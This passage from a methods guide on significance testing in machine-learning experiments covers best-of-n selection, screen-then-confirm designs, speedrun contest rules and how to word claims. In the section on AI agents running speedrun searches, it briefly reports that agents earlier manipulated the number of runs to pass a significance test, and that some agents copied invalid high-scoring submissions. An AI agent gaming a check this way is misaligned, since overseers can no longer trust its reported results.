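The prior makes a large difference with three pairs and a small one with five. Unlike a p-value, the result also gives the probability that the true gain exceeds a chosen size. Under this model, the five pairs give a 98.5% probability that the true gain is more than 0.2 points. Knopov and Shvai cite Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon (2017) for a related approach, which calculates the probability that the two methods are practically equal.

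The interval is unreliable if the prior is wrong. If the prior guess is half the true standard deviation and is given 12 degrees of freedom, an interval from three pairs will exclude zero about one time in five when the methods are equal. Estimates from small models or other benchmarks can easily be off by that much, as the section on estimating noise showed. It is safer to give a borrowed σ a low weight and to report how the interval changes if σ is twice as large. A paper should also state where the prior came from and that its authors chose it before seeing the results.

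A prior on the gain itself is harder to agree on. Someone who believes that most refinements of this kind change the score by less than 0.3 points could use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. This prior would shrink the estimate from the five pairs to about 0.43, down from 0.5. Gains detected in small experiments tend to be exaggerated, and the shrinkage can offset this, but readers with different expectations will want to see the result without the prior.

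### What each method can deliver

The table compares the methods at four run counts. All the methods assume normally distributed scores in this comparison, and the Bayesian interval also assumes a correct prior equivalent to 12 degrees of freedom. "SD" is the standard deviation of the paired differences.

| Method | Quantity | 2 runs per method | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Half-width of the 95% interval, in SDs | 8.98 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
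| Paired t-test | Gap detected 80% of the time, in SDs | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Unpaired t-test | Gap detected 80% of the time, in multiples of σ | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Sign-flip test | Smallest two-sided p-value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.002 |
| Unpaired permutation test | Smallest two-sided p-value | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.00001 |
| Percentile bootstrap over pairs | False-positive rate of a "95%" interval | 50% | 25% | about 15% | about 10% |
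| Bayesian interval with a prior on σ | Half-width of the 95% interval, in SDs | 1.53 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

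## Picking the best of many single runs and confirming it

Suppose a researcher trains twenty variants of a method once each and keeps the one with the highest score. The run-to-run standard deviation, σ, is 0.3 points. Every variant has the same true average as the baseline, which the researcher knows precisely from many earlier runs. The winner will still look about 0.56 points better than the baseline, because the highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

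The usual threshold for a single run against a known baseline is 1.96σ, or 0.59 points here. It is valid only if the researcher chose the variant before seeing its score. A variant with no real effect beats the baseline by that much 2.5% of the time, but the best of twenty such variants does so 40% of the time.

| Useless variants, one run each | Expected lead of the best | Lead if σ = 0.3 | Chance that the best leads by 1.96σ |
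|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.35 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.46 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.56 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.75 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.97 | almost 100% |

Picard's 10,000 seeds give a rough check on the calculation. The luckiest one scored 0.81 points above the average, and the normal distribution predicts 0.89.

### Design changes that act as new seeds

Publishing the best of twenty small design changes, all run with one fixed seed, can have the same effect as publishing the best of twenty seeds, which most researchers would consider cheating. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment showed that chance affects each variant's result differently even when the seed is the same.

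Picking the best of many runs is harder to notice when it happens gradually. Suppose a researcher starts from one baseline run, tries twenty useless changes one at a time, and adopts each change that beats the best score so far. On average, 2.6 of the twenty will set a new best. The project's log will then show two or three successive improvements, each with a plausible explanation, though the components they added to the final method do nothing.

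### Reporting the best of *n* runs

Some papers openly train a model several times and report the "best single model". Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, found that this was the main way of reporting results in some areas, and that papers usually left out the number of runs. Only 11 of the 194 papers at a 2017 deep-learning conference mentioned any term related to hypothesis testing. A team that has the compute for more runs gets a higher best score from the same architecture.

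They proposed reporting the expected best of *n* runs, or Boo*ₙ*, for a stated *n*. Usually a team picks the run with the best validation score and reports that run's test score. If both scores are normally distributed, then

Boo*ₙ* = μ + ρσ*cₙ*,

where μ and σ describe the test scores, ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and *cₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws (1.163 for five runs, 1.539 for ten). With σ = 0.3 and ten runs, selection raises the reported score by 0.46 points if ρ is 1 and by 0.23 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0, it adds nothing. In some of their experiments, the correlation was almost zero. A team that selects on the test set itself has a ρ of 1.

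To estimate Boo*ₙ* without assuming normality, they rank *m* runs from worst to best by validation score and take a weighted average of their test scores, giving the run in position *i* the weight (*i*/*m*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*m*)ⁿ. This method needs many more than *n* runs. With five runs and *n* = 5, the best run gets a weight of only 0.67, and for normal scores with ρ = 1 the estimate averages 0.90σ above the mean instead of the correct 1.16σ.

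Bajgar and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that practitioners often train several models and deploy the best. That is a fair reason to prefer it to the mean in such cases, but it also favors methods with noisy scores: if two methods have the same mean and one has twice the σ, the noisier one has the higher Boo₅. This advantage is useful only if a good validation score predicts good performance on new data, which it hardly did for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks.

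### Screening once and confirming on fresh runs

Single runs are still an efficient way to search, provided that they don't also serve as the evidence. A screen-then-confirm design separates the two jobs:

1. Train each variant once and rank the scores.
2. Freeze the winner, including its code, hyperparameters and rule for choosing a checkpoint.
3. Fix the number of confirmation runs and the test.
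4. Train the winner and the baseline on seeds that played no part in the screen.
5. Report the difference between the fresh runs, whatever it is, and state how many variants the screen covered.

The baseline needs fresh runs too, because its old score may come from different hardware or may itself be the best of several attempts. If the researcher changes the winner after seeing the confirmation results, those runs become part of the search and the new version needs another fresh set.

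The main weakness of a single-run screen is that it misses good variants. Suppose one of twenty variants has a real gain of 1σ and the other nineteen have none. The good one ranks first only 23% of the time, but it is in the top five 61% of the time. Confirming the top five therefore finds it more often than confirming only the top one, but requires more runs and a correction for five tests.

### How much the gain shrinks

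A winner's lead shrinks on confirmation because part of it was luck. How much depends on how far the variants really differ. Suppose their true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. The expected true gain of the winner is then

observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With σ = 0.3 and twenty variants, the averages are as follows. The last column applies the earlier power calculation to the true gain.

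| τ | Lead in the screen | True gain | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 | none suffice |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 3 |

The lead in the screen is nearly the same in the first two rows, and anyone who planned the confirmation around a gain of 0.63 points would do about five runs per method.

Suppose τ is 0.15, the baseline averages 90.70 and the winner of the screen scored 91.33. Five fresh runs of the winner score 90.5, 90.7, 90.9, 91.0 and 91.3, and five of the baseline score 90.4, 90.6, 90.7, 90.8 and 91.1. The result to report is now a gain of 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.57. Averaging the screening run with the five fresh ones would raise the gain to 0.24, because the winner was selected partly for its luck in that run.

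### The NanoGPT speedrun: a test against a fixed target

Public training contests face this problem on a large scale because they collect the best attempts of many people. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100 processors to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 nats as fast as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. The rules in the contest's README (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*, late 2025 version) require each record to have enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that its mean loss is at most 3.28.

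A one-sample, one-sided t-test does this job. It calculates

*t* = (3.28 − mean loss) / (*s*/√*n*)

and asks how often a method with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would give a *t* at least that large. Because the target is a fixed number, only the new method needs runs. If *s* is 0.0014, the required mean depends on the number of runs like this:

| Runs | *t* needed for p < 0.01 | Mean loss must be below |
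|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.96 | 3.2744 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.2777 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.2785 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 3.2788 |

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the search behind a record entry from May 2026. The search covered a couple of dozen code branches, with one run to screen each idea and usually eight to confirm those that survived. One run was enough to reject a narrower network whose loss was 0.04 nats too high, almost thirty times σ. The idea that worked was a small adjustable correction to the model's attention layers, which let the team cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410.

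| Version | Runs | Steps | Time, seconds | Loss (mean ± *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 10 | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Old code, cut short | 10 | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| New code | 10 | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

djdumpling reports a Welch p-value of 0.0014 for the loss improvement over the old code at 1,440 steps. That comparison actually gives a *t* of about 1.3 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.10. The figure of 0.0014 matches the one-sample test against 3.28, where *t* is 4.1. The record doesn't need a lower loss than the old code at full length, only a shorter time and a loss below the target. The new component itself is well supported, because at 1,410 steps it lowers the loss by 0.0045, about ten standard errors.

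The team then ran the new code 11 times on another machine. The mean was 3.27890, so the margin below the target shrank from 0.00135 to 0.00110, a change well within the noise, and the p-value was still below 0.01. The old code did worse, since its ten runs on the first machine give a p-value of about 0.12, too high to qualify as a record. That machine used different processors from the official ones, which may explain the result, but a record that first passed partly by luck would also do worse when rerun.

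The rule also favors doing more runs. Cutting 30 steps from the old code raised its loss by 0.00375, or about 0.000125 per step. Going from three logs to ten raises the allowed mean loss by 0.0044, which is equivalent to cutting about 35 steps, more than the whole cut in this record.

Entries that change only the systems code, not the learning method, are exempt from the test. *Modded-NanoGPT* acknowledges that this exemption let errors through. Later testing by the holder of record 24 indicated that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281 and missed the target. The maintainers blamed an earlier change to number-format constants and let the records stand.

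### Parameter Golf: a minimum gain as well as a p-value

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest limited the trained model and its code to 16 megabytes and training to ten minutes on eight H100s. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats and include enough logs to show that improvement at p < 0.01. Entries that changed only systems code were exempt from the statistical test, as in the speedrun.

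Read strictly, the rule requires a one-sided test against the old record minus 0.005 nats, but entrants sometimes ran an easier test. *11L Low-Rank Q192* (2026) scored 1.1548, 1.1552 and 1.1575 bits per byte with three seeds, against a record of 1.1748. Its README reports a *t* of about 22 and p < 0.001 for a test against the old record itself, treated as an exact number. Including the margin, which is about 0.003 bits per byte by the entry's own conversion, lowers *t* to about 19 and gives a p-value of 0.0014, so this entry passes either way.

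The minimum gain protects against luck better than the p-value does. A later three-seed entry had a standard deviation of 0.0009 bits per byte, so the standard error of its mean was 0.0005. The minimum gain of 0.005 nats is about 0.002 to 0.003 bits per byte, depending on the tokenizer, or four to six standard errors. An entry with no real advantage would almost never gain that much by luck, even among thousands of entries.

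In practice the organisers accepted weaker evidence. CodeSOTA's *Clickable claim · C-PG-1514* (2026) lists an official record whose three-seed test gave p = 0.020. *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, by the organiser cocohearts, included a chain of six entries accepted at p < 0.25. At that threshold, an entry exactly on the boundary passes one time in four, and ten such entries produce at least one pass 94% of the time. But OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, which adds fresh evidence beyond the submitted p-values.

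Confirmation was affordable at this scale. Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, gives the cost of a three-seed submission as $30.

### Ten thousand runs by AI agents

AI agents can screen far more variants than a person can. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. The public archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, holds 10,428 runs, 2,204 from Claude Code and 8,224 from Codex. Claude Code got the better result with fewer runs, so having more chances at a lucky run does not explain its lead over Codex.

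Prime Intellect listed the main "statistically valid" recipes separately from the search runs. In one summary, a Claude Code recipe at 2,950 steps was confirmed with 31 runs and a Codex recipe at 2,949 steps with eight. The agents also removed components one at a time to see which mattered. This pruning took about 5% of all runs, and in the last round it improved Claude Code's record by roughly 20 steps because some components were harmful. A search that keeps whatever scored well once will collect harmful components, although some of them may have helped an earlier version of the recipe.

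The whole experiment used about 14,000 processor-hours on H200s, or 1.3 per run. At that average, an eight-run confirmation takes about 11 processor-hours and a 31-run confirmation about 42. The average is low because the agents stopped some runs early. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, puts a run at 15 to 20 minutes. On an eight-processor machine, eight runs of that length take 16 to 21 processor-hours. Even 21 processor-hours is only 0.15% of the time the search used. Giving all 10,000 candidates eight runs each would have taken eight times as much processor time as the search did.

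A larger experiment in August 2026, reported in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, used software to enforce the separation between screening and confirmation. It covered 153 attempts by 18 models on the same task. The agents could screen as they liked, but a record required a mean loss below 3.27859 over eight runs on seeds they couldn't change. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck alone at about one in a thousand, which implies a σ of about 0.0013. Fixing the number of runs prevented agents from manipulating the sample size to pass the test, as they had in earlier experiments.

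The more successful agents tested borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when their own noise estimates justified it. They also retested old failures after the recipe changed. Weaker agents dropped whole families of ideas after one bad seed. In 42 attempts, the agent found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss much less than changing the seed did, and several models then compared recipes on a shared seed. This saves runs only if a seed's effect on the loss carries over to a new recipe, which repeating an identical recipe cannot show.

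### What a p-value below 0.01 still misses

A threshold of 0.01 limits the false-positive rate of each confirmation, so the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of confirmations. If a thousand recipes have a true mean loss exactly at the target and each gets its own test, about ten will pass. If a screen first reduces the thousand to twenty, and those twenty get fresh runs, the chance of any false pass is at most about 18%. A correction for multiple tests then needs to cover only the twenty confirmations, not the thousand screening runs.

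Outsiders rarely know either number. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, studied 77 NanoGPT records and noted that the public history shows only the ideas that worked. The four records credited partly to AI agents did not include the number of failed attempts or the amount of compute the agents used.

Lucky passes matter little when the real gains are large. If σ is 0.0014, the luckiest of a thousand eight-run means will be about 0.0016 nats too low. At the rate measured on the main speedrun, that error equals 13 steps, or perhaps a few dozen on the longer optimizer version. The best agent in the August experiment, Claude Fable 5, cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726, far more than luck could explain. But Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* also ranks three other models at 3,230, 3,232 and 3,234 steps, and luck could easily produce differences that small.

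Ranking models by their most promising attempt also introduces selection bias. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two attempts by the same model typically differed by 54 steps. If the results are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, so the best of three attempts looks about 40 steps better than the model's average, and the best of ten about 74. The eight-run test confirms the recipe an agent found, but it cannot show that the same model would find one as good again.

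Rerunning a recipe with fresh seeds also leaves the validation data unchanged. Every speedrun candidate is scored on the same 10.5 million tokens, so a long search can favour recipes that happen to suit that text, and only new data would reveal this. A significance test cannot detect a broken rule or a leak of validation data into training, either of which may lower the loss in every run and produce a very low p-value. In Parameter Golf, some invalid submissions scored unusually well, and other participants' agents copied them.

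## Wording the claim: better, on par or not established

"Scored 91.0%" reports what happened in some runs, while "improves accuracy" predicts what would happen in others. When two methods have several runs each, the right wording depends on two confidence intervals for the difference between them. The 95% interval may or may not exclude zero. The 90% interval may or may not lie inside the equivalence margin, the difference below which the author decided in advance to count the methods as practically equal. (The reason for using 90% comes with the equivalence test below.)

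| 95% interval excludes zero | 90% interval lies inside the margin | Wording | Example: difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Better | RTE, two learning rates: 9.8 (7.4 to 12.3) |
| Yes | Yes | Better, but by less than the margin | MNLI, the same learning rates: 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) |
| No | Yes | On par, within the margin | CIFAR-10, Adam and SGD: −0.02 (−0.80 to 0.77) |
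| No | No | Not established | RTE, one or two million pretraining steps: 4.0 (−1.3 to 9.4) |

The examples come from Knopov and Shvai, who applied a margin of one accuracy point to published collections of trained models. RTE and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, and Adam and SGD are two standard algorithms for updating weights. The MNLI difference, based on 25 matched pairs, is real but too small to matter by this margin. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the same two learning rates differed by 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.01. This establishes that one rate is better on SST-2, but not whether it is better by a full point.

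### When one run per method is enough

One run per method gives no interval for the difference between the methods. Claiming that one method is better than the other is still defensible in three situations.

One case in which single runs can support a claim of "better" is when the gap is far larger than run-to-run noise could produce. Two single runs differ significantly if their scores are more than 2.77σ apart, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. A borrowed σ can easily be half the true value, but a gap of 5.5 times the borrowed σ is significant even then. The author should also have chosen the comparison before seeing the scores, and should state where σ came from. The half-point gap in the opening CIFAR-10 case is only 2.5σ, so it supports no claim about the methods.

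Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, ran each condition once and wrote that "All reported comparisons are descriptive". They trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on English and on two artificial variants, one of which reversed every sentence. On 10,000 simple sentences, the final loss was 0.83 for English and 1.81 for reversed English. In the 300-million-parameter runs described in the opening section, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.008. Even if the standard deviation were ten times larger here, a gap of 0.23 would be significant. The observed gap is almost 1, so Wang and Ma could have claimed this difference outright.

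Their other comparisons vary in strength. On a larger text collection, the variant with the misplaced "not" ended at a slightly lower loss than English (2.73 against 2.81), but English reached the lower minimum (2.20 against 2.27). This doesn't establish which is easier to learn, yet they describe the hypothesis that natural language is easier to learn as "supported directionally". They also write that the first experiment's results "overturn our primary hypothesis", which is a strong claim for a descriptive comparison, although the large gap supports it. Readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which gaps are convincing, so each comparison needs its own verdict.

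A directional claim is also defensible if the same method scores higher across many datasets or model sizes. If a paper trains both methods once at each of six sizes, all six gaps will favor the same method by chance only one time in 32. The claim then applies to the overall direction, not to the result at any one size.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos supported one finding about their Greek reasoning model in a similar way. Of fifteen trained versions from different stages of the project, six had seen only reasoning examples, and nine had also gone through a second phase that included ordinary conversation. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7, and 52 of the 54 possible pairings favoured the first group (permutation test, p = 0.0008). The difference in a single pairing would have been well within the noise. However, the versions also differed in their training data, and comparing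 only those with the same data leaves 16 possible arrangements and a p-value of 0.125. They published both p-values and wrote that only a balanced replication would settle the question. On a second base model, with one run per condition, the order reversed, and they called that result "unestablished".

Agreement in direction can rule out luck, but not a flaw that all the comparisons share. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions across all 12 fine-tuned versions. When they asked the same questions but requested only the answer's letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The long-form answer format had caused the apparent loss.

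A claim can also be limited to the released model. One released checkpoint scored 73.7 on 5,156 Greek questions, against 80.6 for the model it started from. Its developers report this drop as the result of a single run and "explicitly not as a property of the recipe". Anyone who downloads that checkpoint gets the lower-scoring model, whatever another training run would have produced, and the sampling error from the questions is only about 0.8 points.

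In all other cases, the paper should report both scores and leave the comparison open. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how AI agents maintain their memory, is stricter and bases every claim on differences across seeds, "never single runs". It also fixed its seed counts in advance, with at least five for the main comparisons. Writing down the conditions for each wording before training likewise keeps the author from adjusting the claim to suit the scores.

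### Model sentences

Most sentences below use numbers from earlier examples. The conflicting runs come from *Phantom Gains*, which trained a model on the majority vote among its own answers.

| Evidence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| One run each, claim about methods | The new method scored 91.0% and the baseline 90.5%, with one run each. Two runs of the same method can differ by this much, so the comparison remains open. |
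| One run each, claim about released models | The released model classified 50 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the baseline model did (McNemar's test, p = 0.03). This result concerns these two trained models and not the training methods. |
| Three agreeing runs | The new method scored higher with all three seeds, by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 points. The 95% interval for the mean gain runs from −0.15 to 1.35, so three seeds do not establish an improvement. |
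| A significant result | The new method averaged 0.5 points more than the baseline on CIFAR-10, with three runs each (95% interval 0.05 to 0.95; Student's t-test, p = 0.04). |
| Conflicting runs | Training on majority votes changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds. The direction depended on the seed, so these runs establish neither a gain nor a loss. |
| Equivalence | Adam and SGD performed equally well to within one point, the margin fixed before the analysis (ten matched pairs, 90% interval −0.80 to 0.77). |

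When three runs agree, a paper can sometimes make a stronger claim than the wording in the table. *Phantom Gains* also tested STaR, which trains a model on its own correctly answered solutions. Accuracy rose by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points in the three runs. The 95% t-interval for the mean gain is 4.2 to 7.9 points, so a paper could claim an improvement if it also said that the interval assumes normally distributed differences. The fact that all three differences are positive would be much weaker evidence on its own.

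When runs conflict, the average alone can be misleading. The three majority-vote changes average +0.07 points, but the 95% interval extends almost nine points either way, so the average doesn't establish that there is no effect. *Phantom Gains* reports the spread over seeds and no pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds are too few to pool.

The sentence reporting a significant result gives the size of the gain, its uncertainty, the number of runs and the dataset. The phrase "significantly outperforms" leaves out all four, and some readers take "significantly" to mean "by a lot".

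### "Trend", "preliminary" and "unresolved"

Authors often use the word "trend" for a difference that failed a significance test. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) state a rule for doing so in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*. They trained networks that compress the outlines of inkjet droplets into a few numbers, with three seeds per configuration. They call a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation of the two configurations. A smaller difference that keeps the same direction across seeds is "described as a trend", and they report its ratio to the pooled standard deviation.

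Readers can convert the ratio into a p-value. With three runs per configuration, multiplying it by 1.22 gives Student's *t*. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.07, so their rule is slightly looser than the usual 0.05 threshold. A ratio of 1.8 corresponds to 0.09, and a ratio of 1 to 0.29, a result that chance alone often produces. The word "trend" could describe either of the last two, and it suggests that more runs would confirm the direction.

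Publishing the numbers also lets readers check the conclusion. For one comparison, Hashemi and colleagues report errors of 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010 and a ratio of 1.6. The ratio is about 2.3 by their definition, which counts as significant. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.11, so it was still sensible to treat the difference as unproven.

In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, Erden (2026) tested an image-recognition system against its rivals with ten paired seeds, but had only five seeds for one set of ablations and two for another experiment. Erden writes of these smaller runs, "we report those as means with their spread and make no significance claim". The reason given is that the signed-rank test cannot reach a low enough p-value with so few pairs.

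This wording is honest, but in one case it is more cautious than it needs to be. Removing the coarser image features lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 73.0%, a drop of about seven times the full system's standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the reduced system's scores vary by a similar amount, that is enough to support the claim that removing these features lowers accuracy, even without a significance test.

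"Preliminary" is informative when it refers to a definite follow-up. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in a memory that an AI agent writes for itself. In its first 15 runs, from three seeds, the outcomes fell into two groups, of 8 and 7 runs, with none in between. Before keeping the claim that there were two distinct outcomes, the study froze a plan and a grading program and made 220 new runs on 44 unused seeds. The groups now held 39 and 173 runs, with 8 in between, which supported the claim but not the nearly even split. If the paper had stopped at three seeds and called everything preliminary, readers could not have known which of the two findings to trust.

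Other early leads disappear when new seeds are run. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) compares simulated networks wired according to a connectome (a map of a brain's connections) with networks that use control wirings. In one simulated environment, a control wiring was ahead of the connectome across the first ten seeds. Across ten new seeds, the connectome was slightly ahead, by 0.031, with a 90% interval from −0.068 to 0.152.

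An author can check the wording used for a gain by asking whether they would use it for an equally large loss. If they would call a gain of 0.4 points a "promising trend" but a loss of 0.4 points "comparable performance", they are making a claim that the data don't support.

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) uses the neutral word "unresolved" for a gain whose interval includes zero. The paper tests scores meant to identify which step of an AI agent's failed attempt is worth redoing. At the steps chosen by two of the scores, trying another action raised success by 8.5 points compared with repeating the original action (interval 0.6 to 20.6). Choosing the step by score beat choosing it at random by only 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Zhang claims only the first gain. Without the second comparison, readers might have credited the scores with the whole improvement.

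An author can also drop an idea for lack of promising evidence without claiming that it has no effect, as Zhang did. In a short training pilot with one seed, one version led by 1.6 points after three updates and trailed by 1.6 after six. Zhang had decided in advance to continue only if the gap reached five points in a consistent direction, and so stopped. Zhang states that this doesn't show the versions to be equivalent.

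### What "on par" requires

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal, though papers often call them "on par" on that basis. The fewer the runs, the more likely a test is to miss a real gap. With three runs per method, a t-test misses a true gap of 1σ 84% of the time, and a two-sided Wilcoxon test on three pairs cannot detect a gap of any size.

Even careful papers mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of equal performance. Erden calls the new system's final accuracy "indistinguishable" from that of two established methods, SI and MAS, because the p-values were 0.82 and 0.22. A rough check from the published means and standard deviations, ignoring the pairing of seeds, gives a 90% interval for the difference of −1.9 to 0.9 points for SI and −0.5 to 2.3 points for MAS. With a margin of two points, the system would be on par with SI, but the comparison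 with MAS would be undecided. Hashemi and colleagues likewise conclude that two dimensions are "enough" for their droplet model because no comparison with five dimensions reached significance, although they also write that three seeds show "the absence of a *large* effect, not the absence of an effect".

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The author fixes a margin δ, and the null hypothesis becomes that the methods differ by at least δ. The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests. As Knopov and Shvai recount, it comes from drug approval, where a company must show that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original. The two statistics are

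*T*₁ = (difference + δ) / standard error

*T*₂ = (difference − δ) / standard error.

The author may claim equivalence if *T*₁ is significantly above zero and *T*₂ is significantly below zero, each at the 5% level. The overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values. No correction for multiple testing is needed because both tests must succeed. If the true difference is exactly δ, the second test wrongly succeeds only 5% of the time, so both succeed at most 5% of the time.

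Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ gives the same decision. The level is 90% because the interval leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the 5% level of each one-sided test. Knopov and Shvai recommend publishing the interval together with the margin so that readers can apply a different margin.

The main example compares two ways of training a model that both classifies images and detects unfamiliar ones. Each method was run twice, with AUROC scores of 0.6998 and 0.7047 for the standard method and 0.7003 and 0.7155 for the new one. The means differ by 0.0056, which is inside the equivalence margin of 0.01. But the standard error is 0.0080, and the 90% interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either method. The p-value of the equivalence test is 0.33.

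With two runs per method, the test had almost no chance of showing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations of that case, which used the observed amount of noise, it did so about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 12 runs per method.

The number of runs follows from a formula much like the one for detecting a difference:

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ²/δ² = 17.1 σ²/δ².

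The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The 1.28 allows a 10% chance of missing on each side, because the estimate can err towards either end of the margin. With σ = 0.0080 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs, and using the t distribution raises this to 12. Showing that two identical methods differ by less than δ takes slightly more runs than detecting a gap of δ, for which the constant is 15.7.

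Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the number of runs needed per method to 45, and doubling it to 0.02 lowers the number to about five. These figures assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference is 0.0056, as observed, 12 runs give 36% power, and reaching 80% takes about 42 runs. No number of runs is enough if the true difference is as large as the margin.

The estimate of 12 is rough because σ comes from only two runs per method. A pilot of five runs per method would improve it, but most such pilots underestimate σ. Knopov and Shvai simulated experiments by drawing on 1,000 real CIFAR-10 runs. When they used five-run pilots to plan the experiments, the power was 60 to 66% instead of the intended 80%. Using the upper 80% confidence bound for the pilot variance raised the power to 78 to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

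Establishing equivalence on noisy benchmarks may be infeasible. Showing that two methods are within one point of each other on RTE would take 636 runs per method. For the connectome comparison, which used a margin of 0.10, a rough simulation suggested that one control wiring would need about 100 seeds and that probably no number would be enough for another. The experimenters stopped at 20 seeds and left equivalence undecided.

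The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the new training method is more complicated, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 would not justify the extra work. They acknowledge that the original study chose the margin only when analysing the data. This weakens the example, because an author who picks the margin after seeing the interval can choose one wide enough to call almost any two methods equivalent.

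A paper that proposes a method requiring less compute usually needs to show only that the method is not worse by more than δ. It doesn't matter if the method is better, so the first of the two tests is enough, and the constant in the formula drops from 17.1 to 12.4.

Occasional training failures can make an equivalence test misleading. If a method collapses in one run out of twenty, there is a 77% chance that five runs will include no collapse, and the test may then indicate equivalence even though the method's true average is worse by more than the margin. Knopov and Shvai advise looking for failed runs first and treating their frequency as a separate result.

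### What withholding costs

A strict standard for writing "better" leaves many real gains unclaimed. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed changes raise the score by 1σ and the other 90 have no effect.

| Rule for claiming an improvement | Real gains claimed, out of 10 | Useless changes claimed, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, one run each | 7.6 | 45 |
| Significant t-test, three runs each | 1.6 | 2.3 |
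| Significant t-test, ten runs each | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Researchers who call a method better whenever it scores higher identify most of the real gains, but about six in seven of their claims are false. If they instead require a statistically significant difference with three runs, they avoid nearly all the false claims but also miss most of the real gains.

The loss falls mainly on groups with little compute. Of ten equally good ideas, a laboratory with ten runs per method could claim between five and six, and one with three runs could claim one or two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who worked on a single machine with eight processors, would have had to train a 35-billion-parameter model 22 to 80 times to get the seeds they needed for one comparison. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that it would take 369 seeds to detect a five-point difference between the agents with and without memory in the share of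 runs that learn the task.

A small group can partly avoid this problem by measuring outcomes on which its method has a large effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not resolve small changes in accuracy, but their fine-tuning had a large effect on the language of the model's reasoning. Given Greek questions, the original model reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, and the fine-tuned models did so in about 98%. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three seeds, but the reasoning stayed in Greek and its length varied only between 132 and 152 words, compared with a median of 1,010 for the original model. They turned to these measures after the accuracy results had failed, which would be a concern if the differences were small but hardly matters when they are this large.

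Papers that withhold a claim should still publish the score of every run so that others can combine the results. If four groups each train the same two methods three times, each group has at most a 16% chance of detecting a gap of 1σ. Combining their 12 runs per method raises the chance to about 65%, if the setups are similar and the analysis compares the methods within each group.

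## Marking results in tables: bold type, stars, error bars and run counts

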